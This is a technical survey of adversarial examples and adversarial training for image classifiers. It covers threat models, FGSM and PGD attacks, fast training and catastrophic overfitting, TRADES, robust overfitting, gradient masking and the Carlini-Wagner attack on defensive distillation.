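# Adversarial training, the contest between attacks and defences, and the limits of neural network robustness

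## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and what a ceiling would mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The usual illustration, which also appears in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda. A neural network labels the photograph correctly, but after an attacker alters it too slightly for a person to see the difference, the network gives a different answer. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training, recompute the attacks as it changes, and train it to give the right answers on the attacked inputs.

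Adversarial training works up to a point. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard for image classifiers, an ordinary network gets 0.0% of answers right under attack, and the best adversarially trained network gets 73.71%. The leading network in April 2026 was still one from 2024. People who follow these results tend to claim that accuracy under attack has a ceiling below 100%, and that the contest between attacks and defences eventually settles down. Both claims are ambiguous, which causes some of the disagreement about them.

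### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used for most robustness results, each image has 32 rows of 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 3,072 numbers in total. The network uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn these values into a score for each of ten classes (airplane, cat, horse, truck and so on). Its answer is the class with the highest score.

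The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's scores are on an image whose label is known. It is near zero when the network gives the right class almost all the probability and large when it gives that class little. Training repeatedly computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

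An attacker can run the same calculation with the weights held fixed. The result is the input gradient, which shows whether raising each of the 3,072 pixel values would increase or decrease the loss, and how steeply. The attacker can use it to choose pixel changes that make the model's answer worse.

A very simple classifier shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 3,072 input values, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are about equal in size, the random shift is typically smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. Close to a given image, deep networks often behave roughly like a weighted sum. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same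 problem, which many readers had thought was specific to deep networks.

### Two discoveries

Computer-security researchers were the first to study adversarial examples, starting with spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces this work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could evade a linear filter by changing a few well-chosen words. Many people then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, found that their most aggressive evasion worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity.

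That explanation was wrong. They had in effect designed their attack for linear classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), including Šrndić and Laskov, followed the input gradient instead in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online four years later. The detectors they attacked counted keywords in a PDF file, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector, and the gradient method also beat nonlinear ones. On handwritten digits, it made the classifier label a "3" as a "7".

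In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried, and they named the altered images adversarial examples.

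In their tests, a classifier still identified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under random noise strong enough to make them hardly readable, but it identified none correctly under adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large. The group also trained networks on two separate halves of the data. Changes computed against a network from one half, then enlarged somewhat, caused an error rate of 43% in a network from the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The weakness therefore does not come only from the accidents of one training run.

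### Threat models and budgets

Measuring robustness requires definitions of "small change" and "attacker". A threat model defines both by specifying what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claimed defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute. The threat model also specifies whether the attacker is trying to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

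The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares. The standard CIFAR-10 test uses the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range of each colour value.

An orange pixel might have red at 200, green at 120 and blue at 40. The attacker may set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 32 to 48. Each value has 17 whole-number settings, so the pixel has 17³ = 4,913 permitted colours, all close to the original orange. The other 1,023 pixels can be changed independently in the same way. If no value is so close to 0 or 255 that its range is cut short, the picture has 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

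An ℓ2 limit would allow a different set of changes. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 has almost exactly the same ℓ2 length as turning one black pixel white, so an ℓ2 budget of that length permits both changes, while the ℓ∞ budget permits only the first. Real attackers don't have to follow either limit, and Carlini and colleagues call such threat models "highly limited". They defend them as an exercise with clear rules, because a model that fails under these rules will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, though passing doesn't guarantee robustness under those conditions.

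Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings but can often submit inputs and see the outputs. The *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), a public contest organised by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, tested a single adversarially trained network under both conditions. While the organisers kept the weights secret, the strongest attack on their list reduced the network's accuracy to 63.39%. After they released the weights, attackers reduced it to 44.71%. Researchers mostly report white-box results, partly because secret details can leak and partly because they want to measure the worst case.

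Two percentages summarise a model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here xᵢ is one of n test images, yᵢ is its label, δ is the change and f is the classifier. The bracket is 1 if the classifier's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted change. These include no change at all (δ = 0), so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. On RobustBench, the ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, while the leader has 93.68% and 73.71%.

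### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Nobody can test every permitted version of an image, and sampling them at random is almost useless. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Researchers therefore use the gradient to search for adversarial examples. If the search finds none, either none exists within the budget or the search missed one.

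A test by attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of images with a proof of robustness, gives a lower bound. Once anyone finds an adversarial example for an image, that image permanently counts as an error, so the best available upper bound for a fixed network can never rise. In the *MNIST challenge* (2017), an earlier contest by the same organisers on handwritten digits, one network scored 96.36% against a one-step attack, 92.52% against a 100-step attack, and 89.62% against that attack repeated from 50 random starting points. Outside researchers had lowered the figure for this network to 88.79% by August 2018 and 88.00% by August 2021.

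That curve may be flattening out near the true value, but a search can also stall for reasons unrelated to robustness. When Biggio and colleagues first attacked neural networks using only the gradient, the networks seemed much more robust than the other detectors. This was because the networks' output barely varied over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and gave the search no direction to follow. After the group added a term that drew each malicious file towards known harmless ones, many more of the attacks succeeded. This problem is called gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to the attacker although the adversarial examples still exist.

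The remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treat accuracy under any given attack as a proxy for true robustness, and warn that a defence can improve the proxy without improving robustness. Using attacks that need no gradients, they cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not in itself make a defence more robust. Even AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks used to produce RobustBench scores, sometimes overstates robustness. One entry's robust accuracy dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% under a better attack.

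### Three meanings of "ceiling"

If robust accuracy stops rising at some number, the reason could lie in the task and its labels. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are so alike that no value differs by more than 16/255. The picture halfway between them is then within budget of both. The correct answer for it is "cat" if the attack started from the cat photograph and "dog" if it started from the other, so no classifier can be right in both cases. The labels also cause trouble when an attack within the budget makes a horse stop looking like a horse, but "horse" is still the only answer counted as correct. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that people would score only about 90% on the images that AutoAttack produced against their best network. That estimate is based on three members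 of their own team, but if it is roughly right, no amount of computing will get a model to 100% on this test unless the budget or the labels change.

A score can also be possible in principle but require too much computation to reach in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from model size, data and computation, and concluded that reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This kind of limit moves when chips get cheaper or good training data gets easier to produce.

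The training methods may instead be poor. The same group used as much computation as the previous record holder, a network with 267 million weights, to train a network with 79 million weights on more data. The smaller network scored 71.59%, about one point higher, so the old record, which had looked like a limit, was partly the result of allocating resources badly.

The distinction matters because evidence for one kind of ceiling is often weak evidence for another. A leaderboard that stays flat for two years shows what current methods achieve with the compute people were willing to use. The task limit could still be 75% or 99%. The 10³⁰ figure is extrapolated from today's training methods, so a better algorithm could greatly reduce it.

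### Three loops that might converge

"Settling down" is ambiguous in much the same way, since the work involves three nested loops. The innermost is the search for a single adversarial example. The image and the weights are fixed, and the attacker repeatedly computes the gradient and steps along it. The search has converged when more steps stop helping, and Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check. Passing the check shows only that this particular search has converged. In the digits contest, attackers had to restart the search from new starting points to lower accuracy by almost three more percentage points.

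The inner search runs inside a second loop, the training of one model. The weights change during training, so each round of attack faces a slightly different network. Szegedy and colleagues already tried a version of this, mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. This brought the error on ordinary digits below 1.2%, against roughly 1.3% with the best alternative they cite. They wanted better clean accuracy and did not report robust accuracy. Convergence of the training loop would mean that the weights, or at least the loss under attack, stop changing much. A converged inner search does not guarantee this, because every update to the weights changes the problem the search has to solve.

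The outermost loop is the contest between researchers who publish defences and researchers who break them, or between a company and the criminals it wants to keep out. The organisers of the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* set up a small version as a two-player game in which attacks could query individual models and both sides kept adapting. Competitors had to follow the organisers' rules, whereas spammers have no such constraint. Biggio and Roli describe how, after years of misspelling suspicious words to get past text filters, spammers in 2005 began putting the whole message inside an attached picture. Filter designers responded with text-recognition software, and the spammers then added noise to the pictures. Even a text filter that caught every possible misspelling would have missed the messages in the pictures.

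## Stronger attacks and the training built on each

For image classifiers, this contest was more orderly and took place mostly between 2014 and 2020. Researchers trained networks on the best attack they had enough computing power to use, someone found a better attack that broke those networks, and researchers then trained on that attack. All of these attacks search for the change within the budget that raises the loss the most. They differ in how close they get to it and how much computation they need.

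### The gradient-sign attack

Szegedy and colleagues ran a slow optimisation for every adversarial example, so training on large numbers of them was impractical. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* replaced the optimisation with a single gradient calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

Here ℓ is the loss and ∇ₓ ℓ is its gradient with respect to the input. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

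If the classifier is a weighted sum, no attack within the budget can do better. Suppose a positive score means "cat", the score is 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.3x₃, and the attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.03. The attacker lowers x₁ and x₃ by 0.03 and raises x₂ by 0.03. The score falls by 0.015 + 0.006 + 0.009 = 0.03, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A picture that started with a score of 2 now scores 1.97 and is still classified as a cat.

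Each input contributed 0.01 to that fall on average. With 300 inputs and weights of the same average size, the score would fall by 3, and the classifier would no longer label the image "cat". The score would fall by about 31 with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, and by about 1,505 with the 150,528 inputs of a 224-by-224 colour photograph, even though no input changes by more than 0.03. The scores of unaltered images also grow with the number of inputs, but more slowly unless the weights happen to line up with the image.

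Real classifiers fail in the same way. A linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when FGSM changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. A maxout network, a type of neural network popular at the time, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

The linear picture is only an approximation for deep networks. Many of them consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version did not lie on the same piece, and that the FGSM direction crossed more creases than a random direction did. The gradient at the image can therefore be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Following the gradient is usually still enough to cause an error in an ordinary network,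 but training on FGSM examples made it a much worse guide.

### Training on one step

FGSM required little enough computation to run during training. In the 2014 experiments, the training loss was the average of the loss on the ordinary image and the loss on its FGSM version, which was recomputed from the current weights at every update. This cut the maxout network's error on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on digits with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM digits, because random changes rarely give the network a difficult input.

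These figures come from using the same attack for training and testing. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended the method to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and found that it protected networks against one-step attacks. They also found that the trained networks could be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. The attacker uses the true label to compute the change to each image, so a network that sees enough of these changes can learn to recognise the label from their pattern.

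Leaked labels may not fully explain the effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports it with attacks that do not use the true label. The paper suggests that after one-step training, a step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss and so make the image easier to classify.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gave a more general explanation. A network trained against a one-step attack can bring its training loss close to zero in two ways. It can give the right answer everywhere within the budget, or its loss can curve so sharply around each image that the gradient there points towards harmless changes. The training loss is equally low in both cases, so nothing in the training procedure favours the first, which is the one the developers want.

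The loss along a single line through the image illustrates the second case. At the image, the loss rises gently to the left, but a short distance to the right it starts to rise steeply towards the right. FGSM measures the slope at the image, so it moves left and ends at a point that the network classifies correctly. The highest loss is at the right end of the line. An attacker who first takes a small random step to the right will measure a slope that rises to the right, and following it leads to that point.

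Tramèr and colleagues tried this on the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. It misclassified 22.0% of clean images and only 26.6% of images under a one-step attack. Starting the attack with a random step, within the same total budget, raised the error rate to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps gave 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective than one along the gradient. In some other cases of gradient masking, the gradients shrink. This network's gradients were larger on average than those of an undefended network of the same design, but they no longer pointed towards the most damaging changes.

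Attackers did better without access to the network, which was another sign of trouble. Changes computed on a different, undefended network produced a 36.3% error rate, ten percentage points more than the white-box one-step attack. A white-box attacker can always run a black-box attack too, so a white-box attack that does worse must be missing adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues responded by generating some of the training attacks on other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own loss. For the same ImageNet design, this lowered the highest error rate under a set of black-box attacks from 40.8% to 34.0%, but it gave no useful protection against white-box attacks that took several steps or began with a random step. Training on the random-step attack didn't solve the problem either, since a digit classifier trained that way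 was more than 90% accurate against that attack but 18.0% accurate against a 20-step attack.

### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began with the goal and treated every attack as an attempt to solve part of it:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

θ stands for all the weights. For each training image, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause. Training looks for the weights that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. The formula has the same structure as the definition of robust accuracy, but with the loss in place of the right-or-wrong count, since the count gives a training algorithm no gradient to follow. If the worst losses were all close to zero, no permitted attack could succeed, including attacks that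 nobody has thought of.

Finding the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, so in practice developers approximate it. FGSM is a crude approximation. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (It climbs the loss, so the name only makes sense if one thinks of it as descending the negative of the loss.) One training update goes as follows:

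1. Take a batch of training images x with their labels y.
2. Start each change δ at a random point, with every entry between −ε and ε.
3. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the input.
4. Take a step: δ ← δ + α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
5. Cut off any entry of δ that has gone beyond ε or −ε, and keep every pixel value in its valid range. This is the "projection".
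6. Repeat lines 3 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
7. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and shift the weights to lower the loss.
8. Discard δ and go on to the next batch.

A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. A red value of 200 can then end up anywhere from 192 to 208. Suppose the random start puts it at 205 and the gradient is positive. The first step takes it to 207, and the second would take it to 209, so the projection puts it back at 208. By then the other 3,071 values have moved too, which may have changed the sign of the gradient for this red value. If so, the next two steps bring it down to 206 and 204. FGSM would have moved it from 200 to 208 in a single step. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20 and the range is 16 wide, so a value that starts at the wrong end can still reach the other.

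Line 7 treats the attacked image as fixed, although the best attack would change with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, but neither condition holds exactly for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, and found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. Whether the procedure converges in any stronger sense is a question for game theory.

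They also wanted to know how close PGD gets to the true maximum. For several test images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many different places, in directions from the image that were nearly at right angles to one another, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all gradient-based attacks.

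The conjecture has held up quite well for photographs. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, and to 46.8% when the attack used Carlini and Wagner's loss function. In the group's public contest, attackers with full access to the network lowered its accuracy by only another point or two. The contest on handwritten digits showed that restarting the search mattered more there.

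A score of about 46% was impressive in 2017, when most other published defences were failing completely, though it is far below today's scores. The training also needed a large enough network. Very small networks trained against PGD learned to give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

Each step of the attack requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update requires one more. An update with N attack steps therefore takes about N + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one, or eleven times as much for ten steps. The timings in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) fit this well. On one graphics card, a pass over CIFAR-10 took 13 seconds with one gradient calculation per image, 25 seconds with FGSM training and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD, where the rule predicts 104 seconds (8 ×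 13).

### The return of one-step training, and its collapse

Running the original PGD training code took about 83 hours on the same card, which was a strong incentive to make training with one step work. Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point within the budget and used a step of 10/255. With a few standard techniques for faster training, their network reached 45% accuracy against PGD after six minutes, compared with 17 minutes for PGD training with the same techniques. On digit classifiers small enough to calculate robust accuracy exactly at a small budget, FGSM training gave 96.8% and PGD training 96.7%, so the protection wasn't just a result of weak tests.

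The method was fragile, however. Training with the random start and a step of 10/255 gave 46.06% robust accuracy against 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts. Robust accuracy was 0.00% without the random start, and also with the random start but a step of 16/255. In the failed runs, the network gained robustness normally until its accuracy under PGD suddenly fell to zero, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

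Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one collapse in detail. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who looked only at FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had become much more robust. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in that neighbourhood and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the same pass. The network had switched to the harmful solution that Tramèr and colleagues had described.

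Andriushchenko and Flammarion found evidence against Wong and colleagues' suggestion that a random start helps FGSM training by giving the network more varied examples. Without a random start, FGSM changes every value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD, then pushed every change to +ε or −ε before training on the result. If variety were the key, this should have failed as FGSM did, but it gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM without early stopping.

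They argued that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. For the recommended settings, the average length equals that of an FGSM step of about 7/255, so they trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no random start. With early stopping, this reached 45.35% robust accuracy, nearly the same as the 45.60% from the random-start method. The random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the networks still collapsed to 0%.

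The experiment with the pushed values also shows that a network can learn from PGD, but not from FGSM, to be right at places that the gradient at the original image doesn't point to. The two attacks made changes of the same size and kind, and differed only in how they chose the sign for each pixel value. Against FGSM, a network can lower its loss by making the gradient at the image misleading. PGD recomputes the gradient after moving, so it usually still finds a damaging example, and the loss stays high until the network classifies that example correctly.

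Once an attack is strong enough that a network can't resist it without becoming robust, further steps seem to add less. Wong and colleagues reached 46.06% robust accuracy with one step and 50.69% with seven, but seven steps took five to six times as long to train. The number of steps needed depends on the perturbation budget, because the loss can curve more in a larger neighbourhood. For budgets up to 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found little difference between one-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, the random-start method reached 22.24% with early stopping, while ten-step PGD reached 30.65%. Even two-step PGD training collapsed at some of the larger budgets.

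The collapse can also happen in shallow networks and with different one-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one layer of four filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the image. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero brought gradient alignment back up from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters that caused the collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a one-step form of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the nearest point at which the network's answer changes.

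Researchers have proposed many fixes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign that grows when gradients at nearby inputs point in different directions. It prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, but made FGSM training about three times slower, which removes much of its speed advantage. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead proposes checking the network every 20 batches and, if a collapse is detected, training with PGD until the network recovers. This adds little training time if collapses are rare.

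*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) offers a newer explanation, based on changes in the weights. Pan saved a network every 25 batches and found that a collapse which looks instantaneous in ordinary training logs takes about 75 batches. Pan also tracked the running average of the weights, which many training programs already keep. Over the 100 batches around the collapse, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% for the current weights but stayed at 44–46% for the average. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the collapsed network. Along that line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the change.

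The remedy that follows is to reset the weights to their average when accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. Adding the reset to a one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs removed the collapses and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. But Pan made the detailed measurements on plain FGSM training, which the reset doesn't rescue because the average eventually drifts too. The reset works only with a training loss that keeps the network's clean and attacked outputs close together. The measurements are good evidence about why training fails to undo a collapse, but weaker evidence about what starts it.

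### TRADES and its balancing weight

PGD training uses only attacked images, and the resulting networks make more mistakes on clean ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss that lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They split robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get the network to misclassify, into two parts:

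robust error = clean error + boundary error

Clean error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some permitted change.

Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has 0% clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has 50% clean error, and its robust error is also 50% because an attacker can't change its answer.

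Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. D measures how much the network's class probabilities for the clean image differ from those for the attacked one, and β is the balancing weight, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, with the attacked image's probabilities first. The example below puts the clean image's probabilities first, and Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

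Suppose one network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, with the rest going to a single other class. A second network gives 0.7 and 0.6. The clean losses are 0.105 and 0.357, and the divergences are 0.226 and 0.022. The first network has the lower total loss when β = 1 (0.33 against 0.38), but the second has the lower total when β = 6 (0.49 against 1.46). Both networks do equally well on the attacked image, so the higher β here favours more consistent answers at the expense of confidence on the clean image.

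The true label appears only in the first term. The attack in the second term looks for any change that makes the two outputs disagree, without using the label, so developers can also apply that term to unlabelled images. The search is the same as PGD except that it starts very close to the image. It can't start exactly at the image, because the two outputs are identical there, so D is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

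On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255) and a 20-step attack, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on a medium-sized network:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the value rises, each point of robustness gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds fifteen points of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by about three and a half points, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds one point of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by two. Clean accuracy hardly changed on handwritten digits, so the size of the loss depends on the task.

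With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 47.04% under attack for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES score only to 56.43%, so the lead didn't come from stopping the attack too early. TRADES looked like a large improvement in the training method.

### Robust overfitting

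Much of that improvement came from stopping training early. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the original PGD training on CIFAR-10 and tested the network throughout. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the training schedule first reduces the size of the weight updates, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Meanwhile, the loss on attacked training images kept falling, which means the network was still getting better at resisting attacks on images it had already seen while it got worse on new ones.

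Rice and colleagues found that continued adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test data, an effect they named robust overfitting. Developers had little reason to look for it, because in ordinary deep learning they can usually train for as long as they like without harming test accuracy. The effect appeared on four image datasets, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. The largest losses were on ImageNet, where further training of public networks reduced robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

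In a rerun, TRADES's robust accuracy also fell, from 55.9% at its best point to 49.4% at the end of training. The published TRADES score came from a network saved near the best point. When Rice and colleagues saved a PGD-trained network at its best point too, it scored 57.7% against the same kind of 20-step attack, about one point above TRADES. The balancing weight still gives developers a useful choice between clean and robust accuracy, but the nine-point lead came mostly from comparing a network saved early with one trained for too long.

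Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, which comes from training with too weak an attack, happens within about one pass, and destroys robustness even on the training images. Robust overfitting occurs with strong attacks. It is gradual and leaves the network robust on its training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign kept FGSM training from collapsing for as long as 200 passes, but that robustness on test images still declined slightly when training went on too long.

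The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer holds back some training images, attacks the network on them after each pass, and keeps the version that does best. Choosing by test images would make the result look better than it is, but Rice and colleagues found that 1,000 held-back images were enough to get almost the same score. They compared this with several standard remedies on a smaller network, for which robust accuracy was as follows:

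| Remedy | At the end of training | Best point during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-back images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1) | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Penalty on squared weights (ℓ2) | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (blank out part of each image) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup (blend pairs of images) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra images with machine-made labels | 52.9% | 59.8% |

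For early stopping, the first figure is for the version of the network chosen using the held-back images. The weight penalties and the altered images all led to a worse final score than early stopping did, and they hardly changed the best score during training. Larger networks scored higher but also lost robustness late in training.

Extra images were the exception. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to adversarial training, using an ordinary classifier to label them. Robust accuracy then varied widely between training passes, so the average at the end was no better than with early stopping, but the best version was more than six points ahead. By 2020, then, training with a plain PGD attack and a well-chosen stopping point matched the more elaborate methods in their comparison, and the clearest further gain came from adding images.

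## Defences that looked robust and the attacks that corrected them

A robustness score is too high whenever the attack used to measure it misses adversarial examples. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that other researchers later found ineffective. The most common cause was gradient masking. One-step adversarial training can produce it by accident, but many defences had it built into their design.

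### Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Defensive distillation was an early and influential example. The developer trains one network with its class scores divided by a large constant, the temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the classes. The developer then trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and finally removes the division, so the finished network's scores are very large.

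Large scores can make the gradient vanish for an attacker who uses the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which is −log p for the probability p of the right class. Suppose there are only two classes and the right one, "cat", leads "dog" by 5 points. The network gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%, and the input gradient of the loss is the difference between the two scores' gradients multiplied by the remaining 0.7%. If every score is 100 times larger, the lead is 500 points and the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻²¹⁷. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is zero for every pixel. The network still classifies every image as it did before, and the same adversarial examples still fool it, but PGD can no longer find them.

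Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner avoided the probabilities and worked with the scores directly. For an untargeted attack, their method looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, 0)

where z_y is the score of the right class at the changed image and the zᵢ are the scores of the others. The second term is the lead of the right class, and it reaches zero when another class draws level. In the example it starts at 500 and has a perfectly usable gradient. The constant c sets how much a wrong answer is worth compared with a small change, and the attacker tries several values to find the smallest change that works. Defensive distillation failed against this attack, which, as Talluri (2026) puts it in *AUTO-ART*, established the arms-race pattern. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner also evaded all ten of the methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples.

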